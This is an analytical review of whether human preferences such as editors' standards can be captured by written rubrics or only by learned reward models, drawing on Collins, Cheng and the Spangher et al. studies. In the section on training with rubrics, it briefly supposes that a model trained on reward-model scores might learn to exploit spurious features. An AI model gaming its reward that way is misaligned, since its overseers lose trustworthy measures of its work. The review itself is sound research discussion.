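In his column in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati mainly complains that this success went too far. Researchers had begun to make machines learn from data what people could simply have told them. One team trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the rules are simple. Kambhampati had also heard of companies that turned their written procedures into data so that a machine could learn the procedures from it. He compares this to a new employee who refuses all advice and insists on working out the company's rules by watching.

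He thinks such systems are hard to advise, and that people who disagree with a decision can't easily find out what led to it. In one study, surgical ink on the skin misled a commercially approved melanoma detector when it examined harmless moles. A doctor could tell a trainee to ignore the ink, but the developers of a system that learns only from pictures would have to find more pictures with ink and retrain it.

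The complaint about advice no longer fully applies to language models, because people can instruct them in ordinary sentences. But it still applies to a reward model that takes in a report and outputs only a score. If the model has accidentally learned to reward brevity, the senior editor can't correct it by crossing out a line.

Language models are also hard to inspect, even though they can produce explanations of their reasoning in words. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write that people generally can't understand how a language model arrives at its output, and that it is unclear whether the model's explanation matches what produced the answer.

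### Whether a trained network articulates what it has learned

Collins counts mechanization as one of four ways to make something explicit, so by his account FaceNet made face recognition more explicit. Thornton would reply, as he did about the typing robot in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, that this concerns the task and not anyone's knowledge of it. A shopkeeper who recognises her regular customers can't explain how she does it any better now than she could before FaceNet.

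Thornton seems to be right if to "articulate" something means to convey it to someone. People can copy a trained network and use it anywhere without an expert present, as they can with codified knowledge. But readers can also understand codified knowledge, and nobody learns to recognise a face by reading a network's weights.

A person could still follow the list of operations by hand. One version of FaceNet performs about 1.6 billion arithmetic operations on each photograph. A clerk who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish in about 500 years. She would probably get the right answer, but she still wouldn't know what about the face had determined it. She resembles Collins's cyclist on the asteroid, who has time to look up the steering angle in a booklet, except that the booklet is short enough to understand.

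A learned reward model has the same character. It gives each report a score r, and a common method of training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which report the editors will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the model predicts that editors will choose A about 69% of the time. Training adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the choices editors made. The result is an exact mathematical function that a machine can run on any report. But if the model has a billion weights, printing them at 5,000 to a page would fill 200,000 pages, and an editor could search every page without finding a criterion she recognised.

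This shows that "formal" is ambiguous in the argument against formal objectives, which assumes that a formal objective can contain only what someone has codified. If any function that a machine can run counts as formal, the assumption is false, because r can reflect standards that no editor has stated. If people must be able to write and read the objective, the assumption is true, but the argument then shows only that nobody can check the goal by reading it, which doesn't rule out an agent having the editors' standard as its goal.

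### Cheng's argument from the failure of expert systems

Cheng thinks that people will never be able to read the valuable part. Besides the example of Cook Ding, Cheng offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a set of readable rules fully described what a language model does with every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so the set can't exist, and whatever makes language models better must be something that rules can't capture.

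The appeal to history is mistaken because it shows only that the expert systems people built were weaker. A set of rules that fully described a language model would be a much better expert system than any of those. In 1970, the same argument would have implied that no program would ever beat a grandmaster, because every chess program so far had been weaker than one. This kind of inference would also have misled people about sexing chicks, a skill that experts had found hard to explain for decades before two psychologists put much of it on a one-page instruction sheet.

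In a sense, a complete set of rules for a language model already exists. A digital computer stores each weight as a finite string of digits and combines the weights by steps such as multiplying and adding. Anyone who knows arithmetic can understand any single step, but there are far too many steps for a person to follow them all.

Mutual dependence between variables doesn't by itself put a skill beyond rules, because people routinely handle it with separate steps. Cheng claims otherwise about Cook Ding, arguing without relying on history that rules can't capture variables which depend on one another continuously. Suppose the best angle of the blade is 10 plus half the force, and the best force is 4 plus a fifth of the angle. Starting from a force of 0, the angle is 10, which makes the force 6. The angle then becomes 13 and the force 6.6, and after a few more rounds the numbers settle near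 13.33 and 6.67. Real butchery is far more complicated, and not every system of this kind settles down.

Cheng compares discrete descriptions to a mosaic copy of an oil painting, which gets closer to the original as the tiles get smaller but never matches it exactly. That is true, but a description only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. If a tenth of a degree makes no difference to the cut, a rule that gives the angle to the nearest tenth is accurate enough for the butcher.

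The number of combinations is a more serious difficulty. Cheng names seven variables, including the force, the width of the gap between the bones and the wear on the blade. With 100 settings for each, a table of every combination would have 100 trillion entries. A formula or a trained network might compress the table greatly, but perhaps an apprentice still couldn't read the result. That supports the middle claim, but Cheng is arguing for the strong one.

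Cheng also argues that other machines can't help, because if a larger model explained a smaller one, something would then have to explain the larger model, and so on without end. But an explanation can be useful even if nobody has explained how its source works, as when a doctor explains how a knee works without understanding her own brain.

So Cheng's arguments don't show that valuable capabilities have no description. It is more plausible that they have no short, readable one. Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs, but the theorem doesn't establish how many inputs, or whether they matter to anyone. The difference is important because no machine could apply the editors' standard if it had no description at all. If the standard only lacks a short description, a machine can apply it, but people will have trouble checking whether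 the machine has learned the right standard.

### Collins on language models

Collins thinks that machines lack the right way of learning collective tacit knowledge, so his case doesn't depend on whether rules can describe a skill. He applied this argument to deep learning in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018). The website Conversational Leadership quotes the book's two main claims. The first is that no computer will be fluent in a natural language or pass a severe Turing test (a long imitation game with skilled judges) unless it is "fully embedded in normal human society". The second is that incremental progress with current techniques won't embed it.

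Collins offered tests that readers could try. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), a review of Collins's book, describes one in which he used Google Translate to translate "I field at short leg", an expression from cricket, into other languages and back. The expression survived Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers often play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg". In an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, Collins suggested translating a sentence about a trophy that would not fit in a suitcase because "it" was too small. A person knows that "it" is the suitcase, but in the French translation "it" referred to the trophy.

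Language models have since passed tests of this kind. In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the best-known collection of such sentences, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Collins acknowledged in 2024 that the new models handle language impressively and argued that they come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier AI, but he still considers them only partly embedded in society. If he is right, they became fluent without being fully embedded, which the book had said no computer would do.

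By 2024 Collins's criticism had moved to morality and truth. Children learn these in a small, trusting family before they can read, whereas a language model starts with the whole internet. Developers then correct the model, partly with reward models trained on people's rankings of its answers. Collins calls this correction retrospective socialisation. A referee complained that the paper was out of date before it appeared. Collins replied that it is useful for critics to argue that AI builders will "never" manage something without a particular change, because everyone learns something if the critics are wrong.

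In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) make the more specific claim that models lack what experts pass on in conversation. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked their kind of detector, and they decided not to study it further. Some had never heard of the journal or the author, and one reason Collins listed was that the paper looked like a "typical cranky anti-relativity paper". Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small groups, which language models don't take part in.

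But the physicists themselves reported seven of the eight reasons on the list, so they could explain much of their judgement. They couldn't state the thresholds, such as how much an author may cite himself before it becomes suspicious. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone, and they don't report asking one to judge the paper.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a variation of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One box contains a car, and each of the others contains a goat. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles her chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. The variation asks what a contestant should do if the survivors of an apocalypse played the game. The answer from all 20 models was to switch. The ten people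 whose answers Collins and Thorne used all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison was uneven. Collins and Thorne had just explained the original puzzle to the people, which made the apocalypse the obvious new element, but they gave the models only the question. The researchers also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. Those two people may never have thought about the goat.

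Collins and Thorne expect models to solve this puzzle once people have discussed it in writing, and to fail at the next new one. They see the same pattern in an earlier version with glass doors, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and later got right. But when Collins invented another version, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". A fairer test would use new, unpublished puzzles and repeat them with each generation of models.

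AI systems have helped to settle some open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's broader conclusion that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record doesn't cover. But they leave room for this by allowing that computers can contribute to "hypernormal" fields, where researchers agree almost completely on procedures and assumptions. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a program can check one.

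Editors have no such check. If their standard develops in conversation, a model that has read only published reports may miss part of it. Their recorded choices between drafts would convey some of what they had agreed on, even if nobody wrote the conversations down. But when the editors later change their minds, a reward model trained on the old choices will keep applying the old standard until somebody collects new choices and retrains it.

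## How much of human preference written criteria can capture

A model can learn part of editors' standard from their recorded choices, but it can also learn part of it from a list of criteria, which is easier to read and revise. Whether the choices are worth collecting depends on how much the best available list leaves out. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher and colleagues tried to measure this in seven fields.

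### Choices people had already made

The data consist of 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, arranged in 42 prediction tasks across software, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. In each task, a model reads a text and predicts whether people favoured it. Some judgements are verdicts by gatekeepers, such as a conference accepting a paper. Others are made by experts who pick a few items from a large pool, as when a news site fills its homepage, or by communities that vote, for example by upvoting a joke or citing a paper.

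Spangher and colleagues collected decisions that people had made in the ordinary course of their work or reading, rather than asking anyone to compare texts for the study. This avoids a problem with interviews, where people often describe tidier standards than the ones they act on. The figure of 317 million judgements is a little less impressive than it sounds, because most of them are totals of votes, likes and citations. About 16 million decisions were recorded one by one, and the main comparisons use 28 of the tasks.

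### Programs, criteria and examples

Spangher and colleagues built three predictors for each task, one of which uses only programs written by a language model. The program for a story's plot, for example, measures the story's length, counts its paragraphs, and checks whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" remain about as common after the opening third. Of the 940 program measurements in the study, only 17 test whether something works or is correct, all of them in one software task. Nearly all the rest measure surface features such as length and readability. Outside software, the program results are therefore weak evidence of what a carefully built checker could do.

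The second predictor adds written criteria. Language models read texts with their outcomes and proposed criteria that might explain the outcomes, such as that a person reading a story aloud should not stumble. Another language model then judged each text on one criterion at a time, answering 1, 0.5, 0 or "no evidence". A trained model combined these answers into a prediction.

The predictor learns from people's choices how much each criterion should count, so this isn't quite a rubric an organisation could write for itself. If a senior editor can list her criteria but can't weigh them against one another, the predictor would supply the weights. The results may therefore overstate how much of her standard she could put in writing.

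The third predictor, the *full model*, learns directly from texts and outcomes. It is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Spangher and colleagues trained it both with and without the criterion scores and used whichever did better.

### The articulated share

They score each predictor by its *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen text that people did not favour. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The *articulated share* compares how far the written criteria and the full model each get beyond guessing:

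articulated share = (AUC of written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria reach an accuracy of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Chance would give 0.5, so the criteria capture 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over chance. The other 43% is the *articulability gap*, the part of people's preferences that the full model predicts and the criteria don't. These percentages measure success at prediction, not the proportion of a reader's reasons that anyone could state. The full model still ranks about one pair in five incorrectly.

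The 57% and the averages below come from raw scores. Spangher and colleagues had already removed some obvious clues from the texts, such as automatic notices, but had not yet corrected the scores for the remaining *spurious features*, which predict people's choices but are unrelated to quality.

| Field | Average articulated share, raw scores |
|---|---|
| Press releases that news outlets picked up | 89% |
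| Mathematics | 88% |
| Software | 86% |
| Public comments on proposed regulations | 86% |
| Humour | 85% |
| Fiction | 61% |
| Academic papers | 61% |

The result for humour surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected it to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The most useful criteria for jokes include misdirection before the punchline and whether people would want to share the joke. But programs alone captured only about 30% of what the full model could predict about humour. A joke's merits seem fairly easy to describe to a judge who knows the culture but hard to check with a program.

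Some of these averages are less reliable than they look because they combine results from different sets of texts. In the main results, a longer search for criteria appears to raise the AUC for press releases from 0.658 to 0.749. When Spangher and colleagues measured the gain on a single set of press releases, it was only 0.022, which would reduce the share to about two thirds. For jokes picked by the staff of a television hashtag game, the apparent gain was 0.174, but the gain on a single set was 0.029.

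In a fairer comparison across 13 tasks, every predictor was scored on the same texts. The criteria captured 62% on average. Adding criteria from other researchers' methods, plus an allowance for criteria nobody had found, raised this to 79%. A range of 60% to 80% is probably a better summary than the field averages.

### Larger groups, larger gaps

The gap between the written criteria and the full model tends to be larger where more people contribute to the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. For academic papers, the criteria capture 64% of what the full model can predict about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. Spangher and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

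This evidence is weak support because the number of judges largely depends on the type of decision. One person accepts an answer, while a crowd votes on it. Crowds also differ from individuals in other ways, such as votes depending on who happened to see the text.

Large groups may also contain smaller ones whose standards differ but are each easy enough to state. Spangher and colleagues predicted which posts moderators would remove from four forums. With one set of weights for all the forums, the criteria reached an AUC of only 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. When the weights were fitted separately to the forum about books, the same criteria reached 0.837 there. Much of the apparent gap arose because different criteria mattered in different forums. This can't explain every gap, because separate weights for different subfields did not help in eight other tasks.

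### Searching for better criteria

The gap would be less interesting if a longer list could close it. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. To estimate what was still missing, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use for species nobody has seen yet. If the latest proposals mostly repeat earlier ones, there is probably little left to find:

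value still to find ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the AUC the search has gained so far, and μ is the proportion of proposals in the last round that were new. For stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the criteria still to be found should add at most 0.015 × 0.367/0.633, or about 0.009 AUC.

The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. But when Spangher and colleagues added criteria from three methods by other researchers, the AUC for stories rose from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the increase that the formula allows. The gain exceeded the formula's estimate on 10 of 13 tasks. A second test cut past searches short and checked whether the formula's estimate covered the gains that came later. The appendix reports that it clearly did at 18 of 30 cuts, but a footnote in the main text reports that it did at all 30. The formula was more reliable later in a search, succeeding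 at 13 of 16 cuts from the third round on.

A levelling curve therefore shows that one search method has stopped finding new criteria, not that no others exist. Even so, all the criteria together, plus the allowance for missing ones, reached only 0.712 on stories. A gap remained on 12 of the 13 tasks, though on one it was only 0.001.

Other improvements made less difference:

- *Better wording*: rewriting the criteria to suit the main judge added about 0.05 for conference acceptance and about 0.01 at most on the two other tasks tested.
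- *Stronger judges*: on stories, five judges with between 7 and 31 billion parameters gave AUCs from 0.619 to 0.660. Pooling seven judges on two question-and-answer tasks added at most 0.005. None of them was among the strongest models of 2026, so this doesn't settle whether a much stronger judge would get more out of the same words.
- *Other ways of combining the scores*: several kinds of decision tree and neural network, and a combination of them all, added at most 0.004 on the same two tasks.

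The study's criteria came from language models or from a collection of published rubrics and guidelines. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so someone who knows a field well might add something these criteria missed. But experts might do no better, since Cho and colleagues found that a language model's guide to maths tutoring helped novices more than one based on interviews with experts.

### Trying to name what the criteria miss

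Two people read 50 texts from each task that the full model rated correctly and the criteria didn't, and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. One example is the BBC headline "Why is Archie not a prince?" The full model gave the story an 86% chance of being among the site's most read, which it was, while the criteria gave it 10%.

Spangher and colleagues turned descriptions of such texts, many of them drafted by language models, into additional criteria. These narrowed the gap on only 6 of 15 tasks, by at most 0.025. The BBC headlines suggest that the criteria helped little because they missed exceptions. Headlines about curiosities were usually less popular than others, so a criterion for curiosity lowers a story's score. The full model did better by picking out some of the curiosities that were popular. A reader can name this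 quality but may be unable to say when it will make a story more popular.

Another test suggests that words can convey much of the relevant information about a story. A language model described each story in 60 words without knowing how many upvotes it had. A model trained on about 77,000 stories reached an AUC of 0.802, and one trained on their descriptions reached 0.771. The descriptions therefore kept 77% of the story-trained model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, plot summaries with no evaluative language did almost as well as the original descriptions.

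In fiction, then, people could put most of what matters about a particular story into a short paragraph. But nobody has managed to write down how those features add up to a story that readers will like, which is the part that matters for an objective. The model still had to learn that from thousands of examples.

### What else the full model may have learned

The full model's advantage could also come from spurious features. On the story task, the time and order of posting alone predict upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model does from the text. The model isn't given the posting time, but the text may contain clues to it. Comparing only stories that appeared at a similar point in their thread reduced the full model's advantage by about 30%.

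Spangher and colleagues also listed 70 spurious features for stories, such as very short paragraphs, and subtracted the part of the full model's score that these features could predict. This lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The articulated share rises from 57% to about 70% if the criteria score is left uncorrected at 0.665. It would be about 86% with the criteria from other methods included.

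Spangher and colleagues tried this on 13 tasks, and on 10 of them the corrected full model did no better than the uncorrected criteria. They regard those ten results as uninformative because the correction also removes real quality that goes with a spurious feature. For example, a longer story may also be better. Their reasoning is sound, especially since the criteria keep any benefit they got from the same features, but it leaves the size of the gap between the full model and the criteria uncertain on most tasks. A gap remains most clearly for story upvotes and citations.

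Part of the citation gap exists simply because the judge is given one paper at a time, while a paper's citations depend on what else its field is publishing. Adding data on how the most similar papers had fared raised the criteria-based predictor's AUC from 0.627 to 0.746, which closed 46% of the gap without any new criterion.

Popularity is also an imperfect measure of quality. Citations measure attention, and a software team with other priorities may reject good code. A model that predicts such decisions better than a rubric does may have learned more about a field's habits without measuring quality any better.

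For reasons like these, Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge. They ruled out some other explanations but did not show that anyone holds the missing knowledge or is unable to state it. At most, the gap supports the middle claim, that some of these preferences cannot in practice be put into words, and it does so only for the criteria and judges of 2026. The gap could also be larger than they measured, because the full model was still improving as its training data grew.

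### The cost of choosing by written criteria

To see whether the gap matters in practice, Spangher and colleagues had both predictors choose among texts that had competed directly, such as answers to the same question. The *regret* is how much more often the full model picks a text that people favoured:

| Task | Random choice | Written criteria | Full model | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
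| Upvoted stories, 523 prompts | 54.2% | 66.7% | 72.8% | 6.1 |
| Maths answers the asker accepted, 992 questions | 42.4% | 50.1% | 56.8% | 6.7 |
| Maths answers by votes, 1,140 questions | 50.0% | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Software changes that maintainers merged, 202 groups | 80.9% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 0 |

On stories, only the full model was right for 101 prompts, and only the criteria were right for 69. The difference of 32 out of 523 prompts is the regret of 6.1 points. Written criteria still did much better than random choice, with about two thirds of the full model's improvement over it.

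Regret was positive on 13 of 16 tasks, zero on two and negative on one, a cartoon caption contest in which neither predictor could see the cartoons. Several tasks had very few groups to choose from. The most striking result is for citations, where the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria when the two disagreed. But the papers had not competed in groups, so Spangher and colleagues compared them in pairs, and regret on this task is just the difference in AUC in another form.

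The researchers also tried texts by language models, mixed with some by people. No one judged these texts, so the researchers could only check how each predictor ranked the other's top choice. On average, the full model's top choice ranked above 71% of the texts when scored by the criteria, and the criteria's top choice ranked above 69% when scored by the full model. The main text gives these figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the difference look much larger. For maths answers, the difference was slightly reversed. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that choosing by stated criteria sacrifices unstated preferences.

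### Training on rubrics

Picking the best of a few texts also involves much weaker optimisation than training, in which an agent can keep changing its work to raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives conditions under which omissions from the objective do serious harm when an agent optimises that hard. Spangher and colleagues did not train an agent on either kind of objective, but other researchers have trained models on rubrics.

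*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) sets out the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward:

reward = (sum of w × z over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here z is the judge's verdict on a criterion and w is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. An editor might give 5 points for opening with the main finding, 3 for keeping the argument intact and −2 for unexplained jargon. A report that does the first two things but contains unexplained jargon scores (5 + 3 − 2)/8, or 0.75. If the only criterion is correctness, the formula gives the same reward as an automatic check.

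In this example, the editor has to choose the 5, the 3 and the −2, whereas Spangher and colleagues' predictor learned its weights from people's choices. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that recent methods update the criteria during training but generally keep the same method of combining the scores. A rubric with badly chosen weights could capture people's preferences less well than the measured gap suggests.

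Training on rubrics can improve a model by the rubric's own standard. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) had a model grade its own answers against rubrics during training, which made it better at hard medical questions. But the only test was HealthBench, which scores answers against physicians' criteria, so the result doesn't show whether physicians would prefer these answers to those of a model trained on their choices between answers.

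*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes rubric scores as more robust than asking a language model for one overall mark. Spangher and colleagues found mixed results on this. When asked directly for a prediction, their judge did worse than the criteria on stories (AUC 0.607) but much better on citations (0.835), although it may simply have recognised famous papers.

Rubrics can also show an agent what it did wrong, an advantage that AUC doesn't measure. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) links each failure to the part of the text responsible, so that training can concentrate on that part. An agent might therefore learn more from written criteria than from a learned reward model that produces only a score, even if the criteria predict people's choices less well.

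A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on the best written criteria and the other on the full model's scores, and ask new readers to choose between their stories without knowing which copy wrote them. If readers preferred the stories from the copy trained on scores, the gap would matter for training as well as prediction. If they preferred the stories from the copy trained on criteria, the other copy had probably learned to exploit spurious features in the scores, or had missed the more specific feedback that criteria provide.

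## Whether stronger language models can put more into words

The gap between written criteria and people's choices might shrink as language models get better at writing and applying criteria. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher et al., released October 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The test measured how well one model conveys a concept to another in words, and whether more capable models do better.

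### Sending a rule through its labels

Suppose one model, the sender, has the criterion "the joke ends with a surprise" and answers yes or no for each of 30 jokes. Another model, the receiver, sees the jokes and the answers but not the criterion, and writes down the rule it infers from them, such as "the last line reverses what the opening led you to expect". The sender then applies this rule to new jokes, and the researchers compare its answers with the ones it gives under the original criterion.

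Say there are 40 new jokes, and the sender originally answered yes to half of them. If the receiver's rule leads to the same answer on 32, with the mismatches split evenly between yes and no, the information that got through is

information = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

where a is the proportion of matching answers. Here a is 0.8, which gives about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. If the receiver had written "the joke is short" and matched on only half the jokes, the result would be zero.

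Spangher and colleagues also tried an easier version in which the receiver picked the sender's criterion from four options. One receiver picked the intended criterion 47% of the time, but also 45% of the time when the answers came from an unrelated rule, such as whether the text contained a question mark. It was evidently picking a plausible option without using the answers. This problem largely disappears when the receiver has to write a rule that the sender then applies.

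The method's main weakness is that it uses no human labels. If the sender takes "surprise" to mean "mentions an animal" and the receiver works this out, the pair will score highly. To check for this, Spangher and colleagues compared the scores with labels based on human comments. Among wordings of the same criterion, those with higher scores usually matched the labels better. But criteria with higher scores did not reliably match the labels better than criteria with lower scores. The score therefore seems useful for choosing between wordings of one criterion, but much less useful for deciding which of two criteria is easier to put into words.

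Little information got through in absolute terms. When Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion parameters, was both sender and receiver, the average across 449 criteria was 0.043 bits. Its answers contained about 0.42 bits on average, so the receiver's rules captured roughly a tenth of the information in them.

### Looking for the best wording

A concept might fail to get through only because the sender worded the instructions badly, so Spangher and colleagues built a search for better wording. It collects short fragments, such as "no filler words" for a criterion about concise writing, and measures how much each one improves the results. It then adds the most useful fragments one at a time, keeps the best combination and removes any fragment that does not help.

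To estimate how many fragments the search has missed, they use another of the ecologists' formulas for unseen species:

estimated total = found + s(s − 1) / (2(t + 1))

Here s is the number of fragments found exactly once, and t is the number found exactly twice. If a search has found 50 fragments, 20 of them once and 9 of them twice, the formula gives 20 × 19/20, or 19 still to find. For one benchmark, the estimate was 337 when a small model proposed the fragments and 1,061 when a much stronger one did, so even the supply of possible wordings depends heavily on the model.

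The search works well on standard benchmarks. On questions that require facts from several documents, it raised a small model's score to 64.3%, compared with 56.7% for a leading rival method with the same budget. On the criteria themselves, though, the optimised wording did no better than the short description each criterion already had. (The comparison favoured the descriptions, because models had used them in producing some of the labels.)

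The wording a receiver needs also depends on how capable the receiver is. Llama 70B needed only the name "concise wording and clarity". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also needed a definition to reach about the same score, and a 3-billion-parameter one needed an explanation as well. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern is what we would expect from Turner's account of explanation, in which each message supplies what a particular audience lacks. Across many criteria, explanations worked best most often for 7-billion-parameter models, while the largest models usually did best with the name, definition, explanation and examples together. The smallest models generally failed whatever the message contained.

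### Fitting curves across 14 models

Spangher and colleagues then asked whether 1,270 criteria from eight fields, including humour, fiction, news and peer review, became easier to communicate as models improved. They used 14 open models from five families, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. They ranked the models by accuracy on 240 judgements that a program can check, because larger models aren't always better.

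According to the main text, the curves show how well optimised messages pass between senders and receivers, but the appendix describes a different measurement. Each model labelled 300 texts using the criterion's ordinary definition, in four versions, and its score was how closely its labels agreed with the average of the other models' labels. The curves therefore show whether better models converge on a shared reading of a definition, which is related to, but not the same as, getting a concept across.

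For each criterion, Spangher and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve that levels off, and kept whichever described the data better. They set the threshold for each field at the average score of the three most capable models on five simple rules, such as whether a text contains a digit.

| Result | Criteria | Typical agreement among the best models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
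| Levelled off, not clearly below the threshold | 321 | 0.75 | Setup and punchline, endings |
| Still improving | 884 | 0.68 | Consistency of an invented world |
| Levelled off below the threshold | 65 | 0.52 | Parody, a distinct comic persona |

Spangher and colleagues describe the 321 criteria as ones that models can already communicate. This slightly overstates the result, because the group also includes criteria whose estimated ceiling is below the threshold but too uncertain to confirm that the true ceiling is. Without the most capable model for each criterion, 106 of the 321 would also count as still improving.

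Agreement on the 884 criteria was still rising at the top of the range, but for 99% of them the data don't show where it will stop. To test the fitted curves, Spangher and colleagues hid the most capable model's score on each criterion and predicted it from the other models' scores. The typical error was only 9%, but the prediction was too high for 72% of the criteria, and assuming that every curve levels off would have been more accurate. This suggests that improvement often slows sooner than the fitted curves predict. Stronger models may well communicate many of these criteria, but the study hasn't shown that they can.

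### The 65 criteria that levelled off

Of the 65 criteria, 41 concern humour, 13 news homepages, 9 peer review and 2 fiction. Spangher and colleagues say that these concepts are mainly about who wrote a text and whom it is for, and they connect this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. But by their own classification, only about 15 of the 65 (23%) concern identity and social groups, although that is well above the 6% among the other criteria. The rest of the 65 include clear and precise language in news and the length and format of peer-reviewed papers, which are not usually considered impossible to describe.

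It is also uncertain which criteria belong in the group. Allowing for measurement error, 163 of the 1,270 criteria have less than a 60% chance of staying in their assigned category. When Spangher and colleagues split the texts in half and fitted each half separately, only 15 of the 65 criteria levelled off below the threshold in both halves. The total of 65 is fairly stable under random error, but it changes greatly with the scale used to measure model capability. Two alternative scales, which rank the models in almost or exactly the same order, give totals of 12 and 273. The threshold also matters, since all 65 criteria are in the four fields with the highest thresholds.

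Some of the humour criteria probably failed because the models had applied them to short Reddit jokes, and a one-line joke can't contain a running gag or a persona kept up over many pieces. When Spangher and colleagues switched to full-length humour from the McSweeney's website, the information that got through on these criteria rose by 0.066 bits with one model, for which the two sets of texts could be compared, while comparison criteria stayed about the same. Criteria for parody and satire gained a lot, but criteria such as whether a joke would spread online did not, presumably because that depends on an audience as well as the text. Spangher and colleagues conclude that much of the humour group is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, which people can state once the listener has the right material.

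Other changes made little difference. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help. The further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant raised agreement by about 0.035 on the other criteria but by only 0.008 on the 65. How often a criterion's name appeared in web text did not predict how early models picked it up.

### Why examples barely helped

Spangher and colleagues expected examples to convey what definitions couldn't. They added four labelled texts to the sender's instructions for 449 criteria, including all 65 that had levelled off. Three of the seven models gained slightly, by 0.005 to 0.007 bits on average, and the other four did no better. With each of two models that gained, about 40 criteria improved clearly, but only four improved with both, which is roughly what chance would produce. Much of the benefit seems to have come from stopping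 the sender from answering no to every text.

The researchers also let the receiver pass on examples instead of writing a rule. With Llama 70B, four examples conveyed 0.030 bits and a written rule conveyed 0.043. All 30 examples still conveyed less than the rule, and adding four examples to the rule didn't help. Most of the 0.030 bits remained when they put the wrong labels on the examples, so the model was learning little from the labels.

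This result suggests that these particular models learn poorly from a few bare examples of concepts they already have a definition for. It is weaker evidence against Gascoigne and Thornton's view that people can articulate by demonstration what they can't codify. An editor demonstrating good writing points to the transition that makes one draft better, but nobody told the models what to notice in their examples.

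### GPT-5.6 and the problem with agreement

The 14 models are fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, so a newer one might have broken through the plateau. Spangher and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which scored 4.8 on their capability scale when the best of the 14 scored 2.6. It was below the threshold on all 65 criteria. (They also started a run with Claude Fable 5.1, but a usage limit interrupted it and they left out the results.)

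This is weaker evidence of a lasting limit than it seems on its own, because GPT-5.6 was also below the threshold on 64 of 65 comparison criteria drawn from the groups that models supposedly could communicate or were learning to communicate. Its typical agreement was 0.31 on both sets. Even on the simple rules, where a program could check the answers, GPT-5.6 was more accurate than the best of the older models but agreed less with their average.

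The test therefore penalises a model for understanding a criterion better than the older models do. A low score could mean that GPT-5.6 also misses what "parody" means, or that it understands parody and the older models don't. To tell which, researchers would need two models of this strength as sender and receiver, or reliable human labels for the same texts.

### Whether people do better

Spangher and colleagues looked for published studies of how well people agree about each of the 65 concepts, and found a study for 37 of them. In 76% of those studies, agreement was moderate or high. Most of the studies report a coefficient such as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Trained coders reached 0.82 on whether television scenes contained parody, and annotators reached 0.72 on whom dark-humour memes were aimed at, but comedians reached 0.19 on how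 original a joke was.

The pattern was reversed for the criteria that models could communicate or were learning to communicate, with low human agreement on 53% of the 679 that had a relevant study. Spangher and colleagues conclude that what can be put into words depends on who is sending and receiving the message, so one family of models may be unable to communicate a concept that people find easy.

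That is plausible, but the comparison is loose. People and models judged different texts, and by the researchers' own assessment only one of the 37 studies measured exactly the concept in the criterion. Human agreement in that study was low because viewers disagreed along political lines about whether the comedian Stephen Colbert was being sincere. For another criterion, vivid and specific imagery in comedy, the closest study asked people how concrete single words were.

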